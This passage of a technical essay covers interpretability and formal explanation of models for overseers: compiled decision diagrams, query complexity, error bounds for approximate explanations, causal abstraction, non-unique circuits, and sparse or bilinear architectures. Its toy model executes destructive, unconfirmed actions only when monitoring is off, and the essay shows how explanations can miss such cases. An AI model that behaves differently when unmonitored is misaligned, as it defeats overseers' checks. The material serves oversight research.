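A classic example from Randal Bryant's work on ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs) is an alarm that sounds if both variables in any of n pairs, xᵢ and yᵢ, are true. If the diagram tests each xᵢ just before its yᵢ, it needs only two nodes per pair, because it either sounds the alarm or moves on to the next pair. Including the two final outcomes, it has 2n + 2 nodes.

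If the diagram tests all the x variables first, it needs a separate path for every set of requested tools, because each set requires a different check of the y variables. For n tools, the tests of x take 2ⁿ − 1 nodes and so do the tests of y. Adding the two outcome nodes gives a total of 2ⁿ⁺¹. For 20 tools, this order takes 2,097,152 nodes, while the other order takes 42.

Here the good order is obvious because each request belongs with its own permission. But in a trained network, nothing marks which inputs belong together, and finding the best order for a function is NP-hard, so compilers look for a good enough order.

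For some functions, every variable order gives a large OBDD. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) cites a result that some small decision trees have no equivalent OBDD of polynomial size. A tree can test variables in a different order on each branch, while an OBDD must use the same order on every path.

### Which models have small compiled forms?

De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, compare eleven ways of writing a yes-or-no classifier. For each pair, they determine whether every model of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind that is at most polynomially larger. An overseer can use these results to check whether a given kind of model can have a small compiled form before trying to compile one.

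Networks are the most compact. A binarized network can imitate any decision tree, random forest, boosted tree, CNF, DNF or DNNF with at most polynomial growth, and the translation takes polynomial time. None of these forms can imitate every binarized network in return. Below the networks come boosted trees, then random forests, then decision trees. A few functions are enough to show most of the gaps:

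| Function | Small as | Exponentially large as |
|---|---|---|
| Are at least half the variables true? | Random forest, OBDD, network | Decision tree, CNF, DNF |
| Is the number of true variables odd? | OBDD, network | Random forest, boosted tree |
| The expander formulas of Bova and colleagues | CNF, random forest, network | DNNF |

The last row matters most for compilation because some small networks have no small DNNF, and therefore no small d-DNNF, SDD or OBDD. A faster compiler or better variable order cannot change that. Other networks compile well, as the digit networks did.

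de Colnet and Marquis also found that Boolean networks with arbitrary weights have binarized equivalents that are at most polynomially larger. Restricting the weights to 1 and −1 simplifies each neuron's diagram, but by this measure it does not make the networks as a whole any less compact.

Translations between kinds of models also transfer algorithms and hardness results. For example, hardness proofs for random forests extend to boosted trees and networks.

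### Getting explanations from a d-DNNF

Once a model has been compiled, explaining a decision can be very fast. Audemard, Koriche and Marquis's method for finding a sufficient reason needed forgetting, an operation many languages don't support. *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2022) showed that consistency, validity and conditioning are enough for a model with two classes. Sufficient reasons can therefore be found quickly for such models in d-DNNF, SDD, OBDD, PI or IP form.

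They also covered "why not" explanations, which are the changes described earlier that reverse a decision only when made together. An algorithm can find one in polynomial time by trying to drop each input in turn, as it does for a sufficient reason.

Sufficient reasons and "why not" explanations determine each other. The small model's decision to execute an authorised, harmless, confirmed action in a monitored session has two "why not" explanations: A alone, or D and C together. Every sufficient reason must include at least one input from each of these sets, because otherwise changing the whole set would reverse the decision while the reason still held. The two sufficient reasons found earlier, "A and not D" and "A and C", each combine A with one input from the second set.

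Huang and colleagues use this connection to list all the explanations of a decision, with one call to a satisfiability solver for each. They tested the method on 19 datasets with up to 334 inputs. Listing every explanation never took more than a second with d-DNNFs or 0.2 seconds with SDDs. However, these times exclude compilation, and the models started out as decision trees, which convert directly into d-DNNFs. The largest d-DNNF had 427 nodes. The experiment shows that querying small compiled forms is fast, but not that other models have small compiled forms.

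DNNF is enough if each class has its own formula and, for every input, exactly one of these formulas is true. A consistency test on the other class's formula then replaces the validity test, as with the output variable E earlier.

### When questions combine

Each recipe so far answers one kind of question, but an overseer may want to combine several. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* introduces FOIL, a query language that allows this. Its variables stand for partial inputs, which fix some values and leave others open. Its two basic statements are that the model classifies a complete input as positive and that one partial input extends another. Users can combine these with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all" to ask, for example, whether a set of values is a minimal sufficient reason, or whether two people who differ only in a protected attribute can get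 different decisions.

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* proves that some of these combinations are hard even for decision trees and OBDDs. Call an input stable if changing any single value leaves its label the same. It is NP-hard to decide whether a given partial input can be completed into a stable input that the model accepts, although each condition is easy to handle separately. Finding an accepted completion takes conditioning and a consistency test, and checking whether a known input is stable takes one run of the model for each value.

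For the small model, the answer is easy to work out by hand. No execution is stable, because withdrawing authorisation always reverses it. The only stable refusal is of an unauthorised, destructive, unconfirmed action in a monitored session. Changing any one of these four values still leaves a ground for refusing.

The hardness result also limits Shi and colleagues' robustness calculation, whose first round keeps exactly the stable images. A polynomial-time method for turning any OBDD into an OBDD of its stable inputs could be used to answer the hard question in polynomial time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation can take exponential time.

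Restricting either the query or the diagram can keep FOIL queries fast. A query takes polynomial time on decision trees and OBDDs if it uses only "there is" or only "for all", along with built-in tests for whether every completion of a partial input gets a yes and whether every completion gets a no. Such queries can still check a minimal sufficient reason. Any fixed FOIL query takes polynomial time if every path in the diagram tests every variable and no variable appears on more than a fixed number of nodes. In tests on 24 decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves, no query took longer than 2.5 seconds.

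Part of the difficulty is the number of partial inputs. Each variable can be true, false or open, so n variables have 3ⁿ partial inputs, or about 3.5 billion for 20 variables. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023), a follow-up to FOIL, notes that the structure FOIL describes can therefore be exponentially larger than the tree.

*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) identifies two deeper problems with FOIL. First, for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query on decision trees is at least as hard as any problem at that level, so a few calls to a satisfiability solver can't answer every query unless the hierarchy collapses. Second, FOIL can't define the smallest sufficient reason, even for decision trees. It can express whether one set of values contains another, but it has no general way to compare their sizes. For example, if a model outputs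 yes when its first 1,000 inputs or its last 1,001 inputs are all true, both groups are minimal reasons, but a FOIL query with only a few nested quantifiers can't determine which is smaller.

Their replacement, also called ExplAIner, adds a comparison of sizes and restricts how users can nest the other parts. Any fixed ExplAIner query needs a fixed number of solver calls if the two ready-made tests take polynomial time, as they do for decision trees and d-DNNFs. Finding the best explanation, rather than checking a proposed one, may take more calls, but at most polynomially many. Some of these queries remain NP-complete even for decision trees, so polynomial time isn't guaranteed in general. Arenas and colleagues consider this acceptable because solvers have worked well on tree-based models of moderate size.

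### Variables that people can read

The three-pixel explanation of the 0 is exact, but it doesn't describe shape, and a person looking at the altered image sees a 1. Shi and colleagues concluded that the network had learned which pixels best separate the training images, not the conceptual difference between the digits. The explanation helps expose this weakness, but someone still had to draw the misleading image to make it visible.

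Text would be worse. Encoding one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 yes-or-no variables, so a ten-token prompt takes 170. None of those variables has a meaning of its own, so an overseer would learn almost nothing from a sufficient reason that fixed, say, the third bit of the second token and the ninth bit of the fifth.

Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages for people from languages for machines, and an SDD with 28,735 edges is clearly for machines. That need not matter if people read only the answers to their queries. But the answers use the diagram's variables, so even a language for machines needs variables that people understand.

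Even formats that people can read may mislead them. Marques-Silva (2024) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability* that a path through a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many redundant tests. The small model's diagram has one such path, where the model executes an action because A, D and C are true. D is redundant because A and C are enough, so a person who reads the path may wrongly conclude that the action had to be destructive. Querying the diagram for a sufficient reason gives an answer that omits D.

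Learned features could provide more readable variables. With a variable for "h is active", the small model's diagram shrinks to two tests: refuse if A is false, and otherwise refuse if h is active. But overseers can interpret this diagram correctly only if h is labeled accurately. If the label omits "monitored", an overseer will wrongly conclude that the model never executes a destructive, unconfirmed action.

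Features also depend on one another, and a diagram over features omits these dependencies unless someone adds them. No input activates the neurons g and h together, but the overseer would have to know this and add the condition "not both g and h" to the formula. Marques-Silva describes recent work that infers such restrictions for a model's inputs before computing explanations.

Finally, features have numerical strengths, so someone has to choose thresholds to turn them into yes-or-no variables. In an example from the FOIL paper, a tree that tests only whether a person is at most 16 and whether they are at most 24 treats ages 17 and 19 alike, but a question about people aged 18 or under needs a third threshold. The variables therefore have to suit the questions as well as the model, and a new question may require a new diagram.

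### Does compilation scale?

Marques-Silva's main criticism of compilation is that it still handles only models of limited size and complexity. The usual reply is that an overseer can spread the work of compiling over many questions, and de Colnet and Marquis say the same of slow translations in general. Huang and colleagues accept that the offline compiling phase can take a great deal of computation, but say that compilation has still been used in large industrial applications.

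The reply works well when a compiler eventually produces a diagram of manageable size. Zhang and colleagues found that building the diagrams took most of the time, while the rest of the analysis usually took less than ten seconds. This approach can be faster than testing every input, even for a single question. Their work on the 36-input network took three hours, while running the network on all 69 billion possible inputs would take about 19 hours at a million per second.

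But spreading the compile time over many queries doesn't make the queries themselves faster, and an exponentially large diagram makes every query slow. For the 64-input network, compilation had not produced a diagram after eight hours.

Solvers that work without compilation have also had trouble with medium and large networks. Marques-Silva reports that they have recently become much more scalable by explaining a decision only relative to nearby inputs, much as Zhang and colleagues compile only nearby images. In both cases, the computation for one region helps answer only questions about that region. Zhang and colleagues' method can reuse some of this computation when the region grows, but an overseer asking about a very different input has to start over.

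## When does an answer about the explanation hold for the model?

The knowledge compilation map compares different ways of writing the same function, so whatever a query finds in a compiled form is also true of the original. Explanations of large models rarely compute exactly the same function as the model. A pruned circuit, a rule over features or a diagram built from rounded weights may give a different output from the model on some inputs, so even an exact answer about the explanation is only partial evidence about the model.

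### Carrying an answer across

Let f be the model and g the explanation, both with yes-or-no outputs. Suppose f and g disagree with probability at most e on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. In *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, de Colnet and Mengel (2020) call g a weak approximation of f.

Now take any condition on the inputs, such as "the action is destructive". An input can meet the condition and get a yes from one of the two functions but not the other only if f and g disagree on it. All the disagreements together have probability at most e, so

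|P(condition holds and f = yes) − P(condition holds and g = yes)| ≤ e.

If the explanation never outputs yes under the condition, the model outputs yes under that condition with probability at most e.

Even a small e can leave many failures. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations. If all are equally likely and e is one in a million, the model may break the rule on about 1.1 million of them.

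The bound is weaker for questions about rare situations, because the disagreements may all fall there. The small model without h disagrees with the full model on only 1 of 16 inputs, but that input is one of just two that are destructive, unconfirmed and monitored. In general, the error within a situation can be as large as e divided by the probability of that situation.

The table shows what the overseer can conclude from different answers. The second and fourth rows assume that all inputs are equally likely.

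| Answer from the explanation | What follows for the model |
|---|---|
| This happens with probability p | The probability is between p − e and p + e |
| It happens on m of the 2ⁿ inputs | The count is within e × 2ⁿ of m |
| It never happens | It happens with probability at most e |
| These k input values guarantee the output | They fail for at most a share e × 2ᵏ of the remaining combinations |
| It happens on this input | Nothing yet, but one run of the model settles it |
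| This is the smallest change that reverses the decision | One run shows whether it reverses the decision, but not whether a smaller change would |

If e is one in a million, a sufficient reason that fixes 10 of the 40 inputs holds for at least 99.9% of the combinations of the other 30. For a reason that fixes 20 inputs, the upper bound on the share of combinations where it fails is above 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

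The fifth row shows that approximate explanations are more useful than the other rows suggest. A successful consistency query produces a specific input that the overseer can try on the model. An explanation can therefore be good for finding failures even if it is too inaccurate to rule them out.

### A small error can mean very little

An overseer can estimate e by running the model and the explanation on random inputs. If the two agree on all N inputs, e is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that e is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million runs with no disagreements.

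But an explanation can pass this test without explaining anything. As de Colnet and Mengel point out, the constant "false" is a good weak approximation of any function that is rarely true. Suppose a model takes a catastrophic action on one million of its 1.1 trillion inputs. The explanation "it never does" is wrong on fewer than one in a million inputs, but it misses every catastrophic action.

A strong approximation measures error relative to how often the behaviour occurs. The explanation may disagree with f with probability at most ε times the probability that f is true. An explanation that always answers "false" therefore fails for any ε below 1, unless the behaviour has probability zero. The explanation's count is also within a proportion ε of the true count. But to check this condition, an overseer has to know roughly how rare the behaviour is, which may be what they are trying to find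 out.

Allowing some errors can make compiled forms much smaller. de Colnet and Mengel cite a result that every function comparing a weighted sum with a threshold has a strong approximation with a reasonably small OBDD, although some of these functions need exponentially large exact OBDDs. But they prove that some functions need exponentially large d-DNNFs even if the d-DNNF may be wrong on any fixed share of inputs below half.

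### When the inputs change

The error e is defined over one distribution of inputs, and the model may receive inputs from another after deployment. If no input is more than r times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the total probability of the inputs that produce disagreements grows by a factor of at most r, so the new error is at most r × e.

For example, suppose someone tested the explanation on 40 uniformly random binary inputs, and a customer's system always sets ten of them to the same values. Each combination that still occurs is now 1,024 times as likely, so an error rate of one in a million may rise to about one in a thousand. If the system fixes 20 inputs, the bound on the error rate exceeds 1 and is useless. The test gives no bound for inputs that could never occur in it, or for an attacker who can choose the input.

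The multiplied bound is a worst case, and the true error may be much smaller if the disagreements lie elsewhere. A fresh sample from the new distribution will usually be more informative.

### Agreement under intervention

Everything so far also applies to counterfactuals about the inputs, because a changed input is just another input. It may not apply to changes inside the model, because models with the same outputs can respond differently to an intervention, as the two equivalent formulas did earlier. For example, suppose we add a copy of h to the small model and connect the output to the copy instead of h. All 16 outputs stay the same, but holding h at zero no longer reverses a refusal.

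Causal abstraction is a theory of when an explanation also correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes it with two maps from a network to a simpler algorithm. One translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and the other translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with that intervention.

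In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm also has its own group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that exact agreement under intervention doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable, which an overseer has to know to monitor or change that variable.

Here is an algorithm for the original small model:

1. Set G to true if D is true, C is false and M is true.
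2. Execute the action if A is true and G is false.

The map pairs G with h, so G is true when h is 1. Researchers test the map with interchange interventions, which make the same activation patch in the network and the algorithm. Earlier, copying h from the unconfirmed version of an action into the confirmed version made the small model refuse. Copying G makes the algorithm refuse too. The model and the algorithm agree on all 256 pairs of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

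The version with the disconnected h scores 89% on the same test, even though swapping h never changes its output. Swapping G changes the algorithm's output for only 28 of the 256 pairs, so the two outputs still match on the other 228. On those 28 pairs, the accuracy is zero. An average over random pairs can hide a complete failure, so an overseer should also ask for the accuracy on pairs where the algorithm predicts a change.

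### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation of a model can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every mechanistic circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

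They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other, because they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

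These are toy networks, but similar results have since appeared in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that this non-uniqueness persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of a group of neurons is needed to change a model's answer. One question about *The Lion King* required a model to identify Simba first and then name Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was Simba. In 28 of 32 such cases across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron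 in common could each change the answer alone.

How much this matters depends on the question. The 85 circuits all give the right outputs on the tested inputs, so any of them can answer questions about those outputs. But an overseer who wants to disable a behaviour may remove one circuit and find that another still produces it. The circuits may also behave differently on other inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so an overseer's answer could depend on which circuit someone filed as evidence.

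The type of intervention can also change the conclusion, because different interventions can answer different counterfactual queries. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero ("what if these neurons were silent?") reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Giving the same neurons their values from questions about other capitals ("what if the question had been about another country?") had almost no effect. The neurons' activity was nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed something the model needed, but there was no evidence that it was information about the particular city.

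### Maps that fit anything

In trained networks, a variable often doesn't correspond to a separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not match this algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they could match them to combinations of neurons after rotating the activation space.

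This raises the question of which maps to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction the test is trivial. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map gives perfect agreement under interchange interventions, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
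- Every layer preserves all information about the input.
- From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

In outline, the activity in a layer identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can produce a pattern of activity that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation that researchers meant to find in the network.

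The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. Using flexible, non-linear maps, they aligned an algorithm for this task almost perfectly with models that had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps gave near-perfect alignment only after the model had been trained.

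However, the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on new inputs.

### Restricting the claim

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This avoids the trivial result, and the linear maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments roughly tracked the model's real ability. But the restriction assumes that simple maps can capture how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, and a search limited to linear maps could miss variables stored this way.

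They prefer to judge an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. They accept that a contrived map shows that the network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map lets someone control the network. But it is a poor explanation because it gives little reason to expect the same algorithm to handle cases outside the test. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

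Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar pragmatic view, that an explanation need not be unique as long as it supports prediction and control. This seems right for many of an overseer's queries. Two incompatible explanations that make the same correct predictions about a stated set of interventions are equally useful for questions about that set.

The error bound then also holds for interventions if we draw an intervention along with each input. If the explanation and the model give different outputs with probability at most e, any probability the explanation gives for the results of those interventions is accurate to within e. For the disconnected neuron, e is 28/256, or about 11%. The algorithm predicts that a random swap changes the output that often, but in the model it never does, so the prediction is off by exactly e.

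*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides statistical methods for measuring this error. Researchers often watch results as they arrive and stop when they look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals misleading. The paper's intervals stay valid no matter when the researcher stops. In the case that needed the fewest runs, 64 were enough to show that a simplified image classifier agreed with the original at least 90% of the time.

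That result depends heavily on the interventions. The simplified classifier kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Agreement was 99% when each kept neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. We can't use the shift bound to infer the second figure from the first, because swapping a particular set of 128 neurons is more than 10⁵⁶ times as likely in the second test. An overseer who expects severe interventions therefore needs to measure agreement under them. For the same reason, *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines an abstraction relative to a stated set of interventions and environments.

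Even very narrow measurement intervals can leave an overseer unable to tell which of several circuits is the right explanation. In Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 small, circuits with 3 to 13 attention heads all recovered 96–97% of the behaviour.

### Comparing families of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to non-uniqueness by comparing families of networks. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models share an interpretation, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then test how well a linear map can convert one network's internal activity into another's. If the models share an interpretation, a variant should be no closer by this measure to its own original than to the other model.

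The first test used 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others count its elements. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of naming the recipient, similarity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

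This could let researchers study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Sun and Toneva suggest Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B as such a pair for this task. But the similarity score does not bound disagreement, so an overseer who wants to transfer an answer would still need to measure e on the larger model.

### What the evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses a model's refusals to show how easily a conclusion can go beyond the evidence:

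| Evidence | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in a layer predicts refusal | It is possible to read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activity changes the refusal rate | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| A change would have caused refusal on one prompt | It would have done so in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

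Anyone with the weights can test a counterfactual claim about a named neuron on a single prompt by forcing the neuron's value and rerunning the prompt. The paper is therefore too pessimistic about such claims when it regards counterfactual claims about single prompts as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Its warning is fair for claims about concepts. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" can be answered only by choosing a map between the model's activity and the concept of harm, and several maps may pass the same tests.

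Hu and colleagues add that a component can be causally relevant without having the role researchers give it. They recommend stating what the component is supposed to do, then finding an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results. In the original small model, holding h at zero turns one refusal into an execution. Based on this result, h could be a detector of dangerous actions or a general refusal signal. The two accounts predict different results for an unauthorised action that is destructive, unconfirmed and monitored. If h were a general refusal signal, holding it at zero should make the model execute this action too, but the model still refuses.

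## Can models be built so that more questions become tractable?

Developers can train a model under restrictions that make it easier to query, or leave the model unchanged and fit a simpler stand-in to its behaviour. If people use the restricted model itself, exact answers about it apply directly to the system in use, whereas exact answers about a stand-in apply to the original model only as far as the two agree.

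### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

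The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when the rest was held at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar prediction error. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another records which kind they are, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Because the circuit has only 12 nodes, an overseer could test the effect of removing every possible subset of them.

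Reading a circuit can also suggest where the model will fail. One model tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model fails this way, and so do dense models of similar ability.

However, weight sparsity does not make any of the hard queries easy in general. The networks that Barceló and colleagues built from "and", "or" and "not" operations need only a few connections per neuron, so questions about all inputs are still hard for sparse networks. The expander formulas that have no small DNNF also have few connections per variable. A network is easier to compile if its connections stay within small groups, which weight sparsity does not require.

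Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

Some later models restrict activity instead of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories that lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block be active at once. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy whether the neuron would be active, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. In 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced the sparse model's prediction almost fully, and the median was 12. But the sparse model had eight times as many neurons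 as the dense one.

Weights in sparse models can also be easier to describe individually. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short Python function to predict when each weight matters, then tested the function on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. An overseer can use these functions to decide where to look for a weight's effect, but most of the nonzero weights still have no such description.

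### Small circuits can still be wrong

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits the model does not use. In one test, Drori replaced the correct pronouns with nonsensical answers: "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that got over 95% of answers right, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task.

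Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many circuits did almost exactly that. When both people had the same gender, these circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero, while the full model gave it 81% on average. An overseer who queried one of these circuits would get a clear answer about a rule that the full model does not follow.

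Drori blames the search and does not reject sparse training. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports similar trouble with larger but less sparse models that predict steps in short logical proofs. Two models appeared to share most of their important attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

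Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to stand in for existing dense ones, with "bridges" between the layers that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of mark. One intervention therefore carried over to the dense model, but the circuit still describes the sparse one.

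### Layers that are polynomials

Another approach changes the functions that a model's layers can compute. An ordinary MLP block applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums instead, computing

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs, with fixed coefficients. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses this to analyse a layer from its weights alone, by collecting the coefficients in a three-dimensional table called a third-order tensor.

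Bilinear layers make some questions about all inputs easy to answer. To test whether two bilinear layers always agree on real-valued inputs, an algorithm only has to compare their coefficients. It can also find an output's largest value over all input vectors of length one by computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the coefficients. For example, the output 2x₁x₂ is at most 1 on these vectors, and it reaches 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both about 0.71.

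The difficulty depends heavily on which inputs are allowed, though. If each input must be 0 or 1, finding the largest output is NP-hard. The sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the connections of a graph counts the connections between nodes marked 0 and nodes marked 1, so maximizing it means finding the split that cuts the most connections, a known NP-hard problem.

Stacking layers also makes the polynomials much larger. With 100 inputs, one layer has up to 5,050 different products per output, while two layers have about 4.4 million. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that the tensor for a whole deep network can be impractical to build. It instead uses the layers' smaller tensors to represent each network and measure how similar two networks are. This measurement is close to the equivalence query, but it does not find the worst input.

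Bilinear models seem to lose little capability. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with 500 million parameters and found that the version with bilinear layers and a similar form of attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. Further training can sometimes convert an existing model into a bilinear variant, as *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports for TinyLlama-1.1B, but answers then concern the variant rather than the original model.

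An unmodified transformer can also be written as a tensor, as the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes, but the tensor depends on the input. So, like an attribution graph, it can be used to answer questions only about the input that produced it.

### Rewriting a model without changing its function

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting a model's structure while keeping its function. They draw the model as boxes joined by wires and count the bits needed to describe both. A rewrite counts as an improvement if it computes the same function in fewer bits and any added difficulty for people interpreting the parts is no greater than the saving.

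Their worked example is a classifier with 64 inputs that identifies an animal and its colour. It takes 2,096 bits when written as a single box. A version in which the two decisions share an intermediate step takes 1,824 bits. In the final version, the colour decision no longer uses that step, and the total falls to 1,744 bits.

The final version is also easier to query, although Gauderis and colleagues do not measure this. The animal decision now uses 32 of the inputs and the colour decision uses the other 32, so the two are decomposable. An overseer who wants to know whether the classifier can ever output a particular animal with a particular colour can check the animal and the colour separately.

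A shorter description won't always support more queries. A list of conditions may be exponentially shorter than an equivalent DNNF, but it does not support a consistency test. Someone who wanted a rewrite to support more queries would have to reward decomposability or determinism directly. The framework also allows approximate rewrites, whose answers need the same caution as answers from a stand-in. The framework has not yet been tried on trained models, but the paper suggests automating it with tensor networks.

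### Additive models

A generalised additive model lets each input contribute separately and adds up the results:

total = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

An additive classifier outputs yes if the sum of its functions' outputs reaches a threshold. The functions can be smooth curves called splines, groups of decision trees, or small neural networks. If they are neural networks, the classifier is called a neural additive model.

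The small model happens to fit this form. It executes an action exactly when 3A − D + C − M is at least 2. For the authorised, destructive, unconfirmed action in a monitored session, the total is 1. Making the action harmless, confirming it or switching off monitoring would each add the missing 1, which gives the same three counterfactuals as before. As with a perceptron, an algorithm can find the smallest change by starting with the most influential inputs.

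To do this, it has to know the highest and lowest value of each function. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty therefore depends on the kind of input. If each input has only a few possible values, an algorithm can try them all, however complicated the function is, but finding the lowest value of a neural network with a continuous input is itself hard.

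| Question | Ordinary network | Additive model, few values per input | Neural additive model, continuous inputs | Spline model, continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs fix the decision? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | P |
| What is the smallest set that fixes it? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P | coNP-hard | P |
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | NP-complete | P | NP-complete | P |
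| Is an input always redundant? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P |
| What share of completions keeps the decision? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Counting is hard in every column because it requires working out how often the contributions add up to at least the threshold. When each input can take only a few values, rounding the coefficients makes counting feasible, for the same reason that a neuron with small whole-number weights has a small decision diagram.

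Redundancy is easier with splines and continuous inputs because the other inputs can usually bring the total very close to the threshold. Any function that varies can then tip the decision, so the algorithm only has to check whether the function is zero everywhere. (A model that always gives the same answer is an obvious exception.)

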